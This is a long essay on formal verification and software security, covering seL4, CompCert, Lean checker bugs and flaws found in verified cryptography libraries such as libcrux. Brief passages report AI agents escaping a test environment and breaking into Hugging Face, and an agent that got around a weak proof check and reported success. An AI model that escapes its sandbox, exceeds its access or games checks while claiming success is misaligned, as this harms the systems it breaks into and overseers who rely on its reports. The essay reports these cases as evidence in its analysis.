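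The operators' accounts give this explanation little support. Microsoft (2026) traces its outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers that connect users to their email. An earlier fix did introduce the defect, but a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says the company rolled the fix out over several weeks from July, and that it then ran for more than three months without a problem. In that statement, he doesn't say whether the fix was for security.

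The defect made servers lock up under heavy load, especially those with many processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on machines with fewer. On the day of the outage, the servers were also carrying traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service, and about 14% of capacity was out of use. When North American traffic peaked, some servers froze, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the others, which froze too. This rerouting was meant to aid recovery but spread the damage, as a recovery measure did in the AT&T failure of 1990. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help because the change was months old. A slower rollout would probably not have prevented the outage.

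On 13 November the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. A flood of data had disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 regional control centres, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The contractor L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre cable. It said years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). Neither account mentions a security patch.

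JPMorgan blamed a software bug in one of its own hardware systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release that morning but didn't say what it was for. It could have been a hurried security fix. United disclosed only a technology problem with no sign of an attack.

There is good evidence that changes to software and equipment caused several of these outages, but much weaker evidence that hurried security patches did. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that nothing so far indicated a link between them. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures are better evidence of the harm hurried security work can do, because both companies explained what they had changed and why.

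### What the attack records miss

A catalogue of exploited flaws can include only those used in attacks that somebody noticed. The earliest traces of the iPhone attack on Kaspersky dated from 2019, so even a security company had missed it for about four years. Decoy machines mostly attract people who attack everything they can reach, so they will probably miss a spy who uses a zero-day on a few chosen targets. The 1.4% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. It also doesn't measure damage, because a flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one victim or a million.

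The records also reflect what attacks used to cost. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of an exploit from $100,000 to $1,000 lowered the number of victims needed from 2,000 to 20. At the lower cost, many flaws that attackers had ignored would be worth using. The stable share suggests that this hadn't happened on a large scale by November 2026, but capable models had been available for only a few months, and their makers still restricted access to some of the strongest.

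Exploiting a flaw once it has been found may also be getting cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reports that the break-in took hours and that a person would probably have needed weeks. The agents weren't trying to make money, so the break-in didn't need to earn back its cost.

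## The verified kernel seL4 and compiler CompCert under attack

*Formal verification* comes closest to producing a program with no faults, which would never need an emergency patch. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Hoare's generation expected large programs to need such proofs. The two standard examples of verified software are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the language C. People or programs have tried hard to make both of them fail.

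### Every input at once

Suppose someone repairs fingerd so that it stops copying after 511 characters. A tester can try lines of 10, 511 and 600 characters and see that nothing goes wrong. But there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible lines of 600 characters, so nobody can try them all.

A short proof covers lines of any length. Let *i* be the number of characters copied so far. It starts at 0. The program copies another character only if *i* is below 511, and then adds one to *i*, so *i* is still at most 511 afterwards. Every character and the end marker therefore fit in the 512 bytes, which are numbered 0 to 511. A statement that stays true at every step, like "*i* is at most 511", is called an *invariant*.

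A proof establishes that a program works for all inputs, including those nobody has thought of, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Someone who tries the same proof on the original fingerd will fail, because nothing stops *i* from passing 511, and will notice the missing check without having to imagine an attack.

The specification in this example requires only that the program write inside its 512 bytes. A fingerd that returned information about the wrong user would still meet it. A *proof checker* is a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. The *trusted computing base* is everything unproved that must be correct for the claim to hold, such as the processor and usually the checker itself.

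### What the seL4 proof covers

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can endanger everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only a few jobs, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

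The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first, the abstract specification, gives the result of each operation but not the method. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready program next, or none. In the second, the kernel chooses the program by searching a set of queues in order of priority. The third is the C code.

To connect two levels, the researchers defined when a state *s* of the lower level matches a state *σ* of the upper one. They then proved that if *s* and *σ* match and the lower level can move from *s* to *s*′, the upper level allows a move from *σ* to some *σ*′ that matches *s*′. If the two levels start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps, so the C code never does anything that the abstract specification forbids.

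The researchers who verified seL4 assumed nothing about how people would use the kernel. In their model, a user's program may change anything it has access to, in any way, so the proof covers users who are "benign, buggy, or malicious". As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no user can crash the kernel, put it into an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

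Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and produced 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and the researchers thought they could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one place in the code checked for zero.

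The comparison of 16 with 144 somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, because the kernel had seen little use and some of the simple mistakes would surely have turned up later. But the researchers had already tested the second of their three descriptions fairly well, and they still found a surprising number of simple typing errors in it during the proof.

Formal methods moved debugging earlier in the seL4 project, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* quotes an official, McHenry, as saying that they "practically eliminate" it. Besides the defects in the C code, the first stage of the proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected bugs.

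Changing a verified program also takes a lot of work. The team once added a faster way to answer messages, which affected less than 5% of the code. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, because the new feature broke assumptions used all over the kernel.

The kernel also had an optimised route for common messages that the original proof did not cover. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that when the team later verified this route, they found a few defects in rare cases, which skilled people who knew the kernel thoroughly had missed. The extra checks slowed a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further work brought it back to 227.

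### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein and colleagues concede in their 2009 seL4 paper that a verified program has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but they add that the specification is a third the size of the code and easier to reason about. They later reduced the problem by proving properties that people care about more directly.

Integrity means that a program can't change anything without permission. The theorem takes a policy that lists who may read or write what, and guarantees that a call to the kernel changes only what the policy lets the caller change. This proof took only 7.4 person-months. The team could work with the abstract specification, since any integrity property that holds for the specification also holds for the C code.

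Confidentiality is harder to prove because reading data doesn't change it. The researchers compared pairs of hypothetical runs that start from two machine states. The states look the same to one partition, a group of programs kept apart from the rest, and to the running partition, if that partition may send information to the first. Everything else may differ. After one step, the two states must still look the same to the first partition. Otherwise, information it shouldn't receive could have reached it.

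The original kernel failed this requirement because its choice of what to run next could depend on what other partitions were doing. The team gave it a fixed schedule instead. They also had to assume that the owner switches off all interrupts except the timer's. The confidentiality proof took about 41 person-months, including changes to the kernel and its earlier proofs. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

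The theorems apply only to certain versions and settings of seL4. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily verified, and that a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified. The proof covers a kernel on a single processor core, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the multicore version as work in progress.

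The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's proofs take on trust. On Arm processors, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code. The hardware must work as described, and the kernel must manage its caches correctly. Devices such as network cards can write to memory directly, without the processor's protection, so the owner must disable this access or verify the drivers that control it. The original proof also relied on the C compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel against the source.

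Attackers and defenders can both use this list to decide where to look. An attacker who believes the proof will skip the verified C code and go straight to the drivers and the hardware. A defender can examine a few thousand lines of code and some hardware manuals instead of the whole system.

### Six weeks inside a helicopter

DARPA paid professional attackers to test this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher explains that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

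Boeing's engineers were confident that the original helicopter was immune to attack. According to DARPA, the attackers quickly got into its computers and took over the whole system, including the flight controls. The engineers then rebuilt the software, using seL4 to separate its parts, and the same team had six weeks to try again. The U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* describes their access as "unfettered".

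The attackers also started with control of one partition, which ran functions such as the camera. They would normally have needed an exploit to get that far. Fisher, who founded the programme, said the attackers were "not able to break out and disrupt the operation in any way", according to a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In a later test, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the helicopter in flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

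For an observer with no other information, the formula for clean tests given earlier means that six weeks without a break-out would justify only even odds of surviving another six. Here the integrity theorem is a separate reason to expect the partition to hold. The test adds evidence about what the theorem leaves out, such as whether the engineers had set up the partitions correctly. We can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from proof, because the engineers changed the system's design at the same time. DARPA (2025) also says that the programme's exercises identified weaknesses to address, so the defenders didn't get everything right the first time.

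The attackers aimed to disturb the flight, so the exercise was a poor test of whether one partition can secretly learn what another is doing. A kernel also doesn't protect against someone who jams the radio or sends false GPS signals, since neither requires breaking into a computer.

### Secrets that leak through time

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Suppose two programs share a cache, and one of them reads from a location that depends on a secret. Its reads push some of the other program's data out of the cache. The second program can then time its own reads, see which have become slow, and work out part of the secret through what is called a timing channel.

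Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, makes such leaks much worse. A processor often predicts what a program will do next and runs those instructions early. Suppose a program checks whether a position lies inside a table, reads the byte there, and uses its value to pick one of 256 other locations to read. An attacker asks for a position far outside the table. Because the check succeeded the last thousand times, the processor predicts that it will succeed again, and reads the forbidden byte and then one of the 256 locations. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the location it read remains in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the cached one is the fastest, which reveals the value of the byte.

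The program in this example has the kind of check that fingerd lacked, and the check works. A proof about the program's results would still be correct, because the processor discarded the wrong results. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover such leaks, because its model of the machine has no clock and includes almost nothing about caches. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) states that the verification "has no concept of time".

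In 2014, four years before Spectre, Klein and colleagues named timing and caches as gaps in seL4's verification. They didn't predict the attack, but anyone who read their assumptions knew where to look for one, which they couldn't have learned from a clean test record.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed that operating systems should separate programs in time as well as in memory, and built a version of seL4 that does this. This version gives each partition its own copy of the kernel and its own part of the larger caches. When switching between partitions, it clears the smaller caches and takes the same time whatever the first partition did. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* argues that researchers could prove this correct without knowing the exact timing of every instruction, as long as the hardware meets a contract, which roughly requires that the kernel can divide or clear everything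 in the processor that partitions share.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) pursues that plan by building on the existing confidentiality proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, still describes the formal work on time protection as under way. Even a complete proof would cover only timing channels between partitions. Two programs in the same partition could still time each other, and the guarantee would not hold on a processor that broke the contract.

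Other researchers are trying to prove that a processor satisfies such a contract. *Granite* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs of what simple processors can leak, including one that executes instructions speculatively. People still have to trust about 700 lines that describe the contract, a simplified memory model, and the program that translates the verified design into a standard hardware language. The processors run only part of the RISC-V instruction set, so this is far from a proof about the chips in today's phones and servers.

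### A compiler with a theorem

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a mistake in it can put a fault into a program whose source is correct. CompCert's central theorem, *semantic preservation*, rules this out if the compiler succeeds and the program runs without undefined behaviour. The assembly code then does the same observable things as the source, as Monniaux and Boulmé explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). Undefined behaviour is anything the rules of C give no meaning to, such as writing past the end of an array.

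CompCert's correctness theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiler is useful, since a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't protect a program like fingerd, whose overflow is undefined behaviour, so an attacker could exploit fingerd just as well after CompCert had compiled it.

Regehr, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, tested compilers much more harshly than normal use does. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that obey the rules of the language. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

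CompCert also silently produced wrong code, but the errors were in parts that nobody had verified. Csmith found bugs in every other compiler's middle part, which rearranges code to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not find any wrong code from CompCert's development version. The blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying this was "not for lack of trying".

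Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a distance in memory, so it can't reach much further than 32,000 bytes. The formal description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the real processor doesn't have and still satisfy its proof. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction.

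Csmith's failure to find errors would be weak evidence by itself. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that it also seemed to run out of bugs in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, before other methods found large numbers of them. Csmith had been unable to exercise some parts of those compilers. As with SQLite's fuzzers, a new method led to a new run of discoveries. But in CompCert's verified parts, the proof gives a reason to think that a new method would not find much wrong code either.

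The theorem covers only programs that CompCert manages to compile, so it doesn't rule out internal errors that stop compilation. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be a CompCert developer says that adding support for 64-bit integers was painful and that Csmith found several cases where the compiler stopped with such an error.

*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users still have to trust. This includes the proof checker Coq (now called Rocq) and the tools that turn CompCert's Coq definition into an executable program. Users also have to trust the formal description of C, the code that first reads the source, and the code that expands some abbreviated instructions at the end. Finally, the compiled program has to exchange data correctly with libraries compiled by another compiler.

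Careful users can stay within the proved part of CompCert. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes safety software for nuclear plants that uses the compiler but strictly avoids its unproved extensions.

### Where verified systems failed

Distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on shared data, are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified ones, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash a server or return wrong results.

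The bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. Faria (2017) drew attention to this result on a mailing list for safety engineers, where others had quoted only the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues had also studied unverified distributed systems, which had protocol bugs. Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems on which people have spent as much effort using other methods. He is right if the aim is to choose a method on a budget, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

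An AI-assisted attack on lean-zip, a verified compression library, had a similar outcome. The library's author had proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A researcher let a Claude agent attack the library over a weekend with AFL++ and sanitizers. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof system in which lean-zip is written, and a way to make an unverified part of the library exhaust its resources.

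*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a division of the trusted computing base into formal models, components without a model, and proof-checking tools. The table uses this division but separates the specification from the hardware model, because different people have to correct each one.

| Where the failure lay | Examples | What people have done about it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Some of the bugs in the distributed systems | Proved simpler properties as well, such as seL4's integrity |
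| Model of the hardware | Timing channels in seL4; CompCert's missing 16-bit limit | Described the hardware in more detail |
| Unverified code | CompCert's early silent errors; seL4's fast message route; Lean's runtime | Extended the proof, or fuzzed what it leaves out |
| Tools | Some of the bugs in the distributed systems; false proofs accepted by Lean | Fuzzed the tools; used a second checker |

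A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong, so the error can go unnoticed. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and its proofs. One routine passed verification even though it was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support.

### Attacks on the proof checker

The seL4 Foundation considers it very unlikely that its proof checker has accepted a wrong proof, because checking proofs is easy for computers. This is reasonable when the people writing the proof want it to be right. But a proof checker has an operational profile too, and until recently it consisted almost entirely of proofs written in good faith.

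In July 2026 somebody published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean accepted it with its strictest checking on, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker. Three days later a researcher traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that everything else relies on. Separately written checkers can evidently fail together, as separately written flight programs can.

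*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) revealed another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made Lean accept a "proof" of the theorem that was only a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's genuine proof had taken 13 million lines.

Neither bug gives much reason to doubt older proofs, because people writing proofs in good faith would rarely trigger such a flaw. The bugs also don't affect seL4 or CompCert, whose proofs use other checkers. They matter most to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers. Openwall warns that a malicious software package could contain unsound results that appear to have been checked.

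Researchers have also begun to search for such faults. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how random programs generated by Csmith exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, and how Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith. Fuzzing also found errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to confirm that a circuit matches its description.

A sound checker matters more when AI agents write the proofs, because they try many approaches and keep whatever it accepts. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, one agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified checkers for the results of other tools. An independent review still found a false proof that had passed because two components interpreted the same text differently and the system relied on both.

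## Verified cryptographic code under attack

Firefox and Chrome both use formally verified code for some of their encryption, so anyone who opens a web page in either browser is probably running it. Cryptography suits formal verification because a function that multiplies two large numbers or encrypts a block of data is often only a few hundred lines long, and a published standard defines the correct result for every input. The people writing the proof therefore know fairly precisely what they have to prove.

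Cryptographic code is also a good target for attackers, because a server has to use its secret key in calculations on numbers that strangers send it. A single wrong or slow answer can reveal part of that key.

### A lost carry

Many kinds of encryption use numbers of hundreds or thousands of bits, which are too long for a processor to handle in one step. The program splits each number into pieces, usually of 64 bits, and does arithmetic piece by piece, as people do it digit by digit. When the total in one piece gets too large, the program carries 1 into the next. Programmers sometimes fail to handle a carry that occurs only for a few unusual combinations of values.

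OpenSSL's routine for squaring large numbers had such an error until January 2015. Its developers put the chance that a random number would trigger it on a 64-bit machine at one in 2¹²⁸, the same as the chance of guessing two whole pieces correctly. If a billion computers each squared a billion random numbers a second, they would take about eleven trillion years on average to produce a wrong answer.

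Pieter Wuille found the error while working on a signature library for Bitcoin. The library's tests used numbers with long runs of ones and long runs of zeros, which trigger rare carries far more often than random numbers do. In the earlier model's terms, *q* was 2⁻¹²⁸, but *a* was large enough for one project's tests to find the error.

OpenSSL's developers knew of no way to exploit that error, but an older one let attackers recover private keys. In 2012 Brumley, Barbosa, Page and Vercauteren attacked OpenSSL 0.9.8g, which occasionally made arithmetic errors on the widely used elliptic curve P-256. They sent a server public keys chosen so that the next unknown part of its private key determined whether an error occurred. If one did, the connection failed. The attack recovered the whole key after 633 attempts, but it required the server to use the same key each time. They also showed that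 formal verification could have detected the bug.

### What HACL*, EverCrypt and Fiat Cryptography prove

Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote the library HACL* in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. A translator then turns most of it into C. According to the documentation of Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4*, the proofs establish three properties of the F* code, including that it is memory-safe and that its results match a mathematical specification. A lost carry would therefore make the proof fail.

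The third property is *secret independence*, and code that has it is often called constant-time. The program never uses a secret to decide which instruction to run next or which memory address to read, since an attacker could detect either choice by timing the program. HACL* gives secret values their own type. Programmers can add and multiply these values, but the type checker rejects code that branches on them or uses them as positions in a table.

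EverCrypt combines HACL* with assembly code and picks the fastest version that the processor can run. Its developers proved that all versions of an algorithm meet the same specification. They also checked the assembly code for secret independence at the level of processor instructions. Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, takes a prime number and generates the arithmetic code for an elliptic curve, with a proof that the answers are correct. The generated code has no branches, which removes an obvious source of timing leaks, but the proof does not cover timing.

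Firefox has used HACL* since 2017, and Chrome uses Fiat Cryptography's arithmetic through Google's library BoringSSL. Linux took code from both projects in 2020.

These proofs don't show that an algorithm is hard to break. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a devastating attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that the proposed attack needed more computation than known attacks. If the rumours had been true, a perfectly verified implementation of either standard would have been as exposed as any other.

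Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on HACL* from the start, describes the project's record in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). The project generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of F*, and the translator adds 1,800 lines of C that nobody has verified. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles byte order on processors the team hadn't tested.

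The unverified lines make up just over 1% of the output, so they should contain about 1% of the bugs if proof made no difference. The comparison is fairer than most because both kinds of code had the same users over the same nine years. However, the unverified lines handle differences between machines, where mistakes are common in any project, and the figures come from one of the library's authors.

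### Faults outside the proofs in libcrux

Bhargavan now leads Cryspen, a French company that has extended this work to Rust. Its library libcrux contains HACL* code translated into Rust and new implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA that its programmers wrote directly in Rust. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues describe hax, the tool they use to verify the new code. It translates Rust into the languages of several proof systems. According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off, CE Labs, in June 2026.

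In November 2025 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same starting value on two ARM computers. One computer lacked a processor instruction used in the hash function SHA-3, so the library substituted ordinary code that nobody had verified. That code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted every hash. Bhargavan writes that he introduced the bug himself, in code that his test machines never ran.

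Nadim Kobeissi, of the auditing firm Symbolic Software, then looked for more faults. The firm's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) lists five, all in unverified code. The most dangerous was in hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to somebody's public key. Every message needs a *nonce*, a number never used before with the same key. The library derived it from a 32-bit message counter, which in released versions returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, causing nonces to repeat. With the common cipher AES-GCM, repeated nonces let an attacker forge messages. A connection carrying a thousand messages a second would take fifty days to reach that point, and few users would send enough traffic to trigger the fault.

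The same library also skipped a check that its standard requires for incoming keys. In another component, a verified AES-GCM function correctly reported that a message was invalid, but the unverified code around it crashed because somebody had commented out the proper error handling.

Two of the five are minor. One reduces the number of possible Ed25519 keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search. The other is that libcrux accepts two forms of the same ECDSA signature. Bitcoin forbids this for good reason, but the ECDSA standard permits both, so it is debatable whether this is a vulnerability.

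Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes a fault in ML-DSA that ordinary use would never have revealed. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is

γ₁ − β = 131,072 − 78 = 130,994.

The programmer had doubled γ₁ by mistake, so the verifier compared the numbers with 262,066. But the signature format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never fail. An honest signer discards any attempt that breaks the real limit and tries again, so honest signatures all passed. A dishonest signer could produce a signature that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected, which can cause trouble in systems where many computers must agree on whether a signature is valid. The fault probably gives little help to a forger without the key, since it raises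 the effective limit by less than 0.1%.

The verifier also failed to check the last of several running totals in a signature. Symbolic Software warned that this could help someone forge signatures. But RustSec, which catalogues vulnerabilities in Rust software, rated the fault as a threat only to availability in *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (RustSec, 2026). An oversized total can make the code try to access an element past the end of an array, so Rust stops the program. Cryspen fixed both faults on 4 March.

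### Wrong specifications that nobody had tested

In a 12 February reply to the first batch of reports, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) claimed three such bugs.

The easiest to follow is a rounding error. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits and later expands them again. To expand a *d*-bit number *x*, it calculates 3,329 × *x* / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder, so here they should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 and correct only for the shrinking step. When *d* is 1, zero expands to

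(3,329 × 0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832,

although it should stay zero. One expands to 2,496 instead of 1,665.

The Rust code used the right formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the incorrect specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But nobody had tried. F* lets users *admit* a step, which means accepting it without proof, and the project's build files were set to admit the module where the code would have been checked against the specification. The error stayed in the specification from August 2024. A line in a second specification file omits a conversion that the Rust code performs. It adds two lists of numbers that use different representations, roughly like adding dollars to euros.

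The third was a false lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. It stated that a function reading 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. The default settings accepted this module without checking it, too, because the check was slow. A week later, Symbolic Software reported a definition in the ML-DSA proofs that multiplies *x* by *x* instead of by *y*.

| Fault in or around libcrux | Status of the faulty part | Did the program itself misbehave? |
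|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 substitute for a missing instruction | Outside the proof | Yes |
| Repeating nonces and missing key check in hpke-rs | Outside the proof | Yes |
| Crash on an invalid AES-GCM message | Outside the proof | Yes |
| Size limit and running total in ML-DSA signatures | Outside the proof (admitted) | Yes |
| Rounding and missing conversion in ML-KEM | Wrong specification | No |
| One-bit lemma in ML-KEM | False step in a proof that the default build did not check | No |
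| Squaring in place of multiplication in ML-DSA | Wrong specification | No |
| Invalid ML-DSA signature accepted on AVX2 processors | Not stated | Yes |

The last row comes from RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026). On processors with Intel's AVX2 instructions, the function use_hint mishandled a rare case, so an attacker who made a malicious key could get an invalid signature accepted. RustSec does not state whether a proof covered the function. If one did, this would be a more serious counterexample than any of Symbolic Software's, because the running program was wrong.

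### The dispute over the word "verified"

Bhargavan's claim is defensible if "verified code" means running code for which a proof checker accepted a complete proof, because none of Symbolic Software's findings is an error in such code. But users could not easily tell which code that was. The README for the ML-KEM package, copied on Rust Digger's *libcrux ml kem*, described the serialization code and the high-level algorithms as formally verified. A status table in the repository gave a plain "yes" for the correctness of the module with the false lemma, although the module's header described it as only partly checked. Bhargavan writes that all the code must pass verification before Cryspen merges any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script that turned on the slow proofs. Both statements can be true only if "all the code" excludes the modules with those proofs.

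*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi reports the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differ considerably in how well they document what they have proved and how regularly they run the proofs.

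Kobeissi has a commercial interest here, since his firm sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. He also accuses Cryspen of blocking his account, closing his proposed fixes and later merging them under another name, but Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, credits him with reporting the Ed25519 fault. None of this affects the technical findings, which anyone can check in the public code.

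Bhargavan accepts part of the criticism. He writes that one must resist simplifying the guarantees for a larger audience, and that Cryspen had begun to rewrite its documentation. He adds that libcrux is an early release, and that careful review is as essential for verified libraries as for others.

A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), attacks the translation from Rust to F*. Kobeissi wrote five pieces of cryptographic code that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning, yet contain a security gap. In some, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust, so proving the F* version correct does not prove the Rust correct. He created these examples deliberately rather than finding them in released software. They matter mainly to projects that accept code from strangers, since one of them might deliberately submit code with a similar gap.

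### Timing leaks that come back

Even a complete proof of secret independence may not apply to the program that runs, because the rules of C and Rust require a compiler to preserve a program's results but not its timing.

The official reference code for ML-KEM, known as Kyber before it became a standard, expands a secret bit into either 0 or 1,665. Its programmers avoided a branch by turning the bit into a mask of 16 zeros or 16 ones and combining the mask with 1,665. With certain settings, some versions of the Clang compiler detected that only two results were possible and replaced the mask with a branch. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of PQShield showed that the resulting timing difference was enough to recover an ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes.

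The processor can cause leaks too. To shrink a secret number *x* to one bit, the reference code calculated (2*x* + 1,664) / 3,329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. But when told to keep the program small, they may use the processor's division instruction, which on many chips takes longer for some numbers than for others. The researchers who disclosed this leak, called KyberSlash, used it to recover keys from a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small ARM chip within a few hours. A similar division elsewhere in the code let them recover keys within minutes.

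The reference code was unverified in both cases, so neither attack refutes a proof. KyberSlash counts somewhat in favour of verification. Cryspen says its development method helped find a new timing problem while it was working on ML-KEM, and Bhargavan was one of the researchers behind KyberSlash. A type for secrets that forbids division would have rejected the faulty line.

The branch that Clang added is harder to prevent because the source code followed the rules. Cryspen's *libcrux* is exposed to the same risk. Bhargavan says that Cryspen relies on careful coding and proves nothing about timing in the compiled program, and the library's revised documentation now also states this.

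One solution is to verify the code after compilation. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM that is as fast as unverified code and is proven correct for all possible inputs. Because the code is already in assembly, no optimising compiler can change it after the proof. Other researchers have adapted CompCert so that it provably preserves secret independence. But these methods still rely on the processor taking the same time for an instruction whatever the data. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 exploited processors that change their clock speed with power consumption, which depends slightly on the data.

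### Verified and unverified libraries compared

A simple count of vulnerabilities would exaggerate the benefit of verification. OpenSSL has had far more than the verified library HACL*, but it also handles certificates and whole network connections, which HACL* doesn't. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner studied eight widely used cryptographic libraries in 2021. Only 27% of the vulnerabilities were in the cryptography itself, while 37% were memory errors, most of which a memory-safe language would also have prevented.

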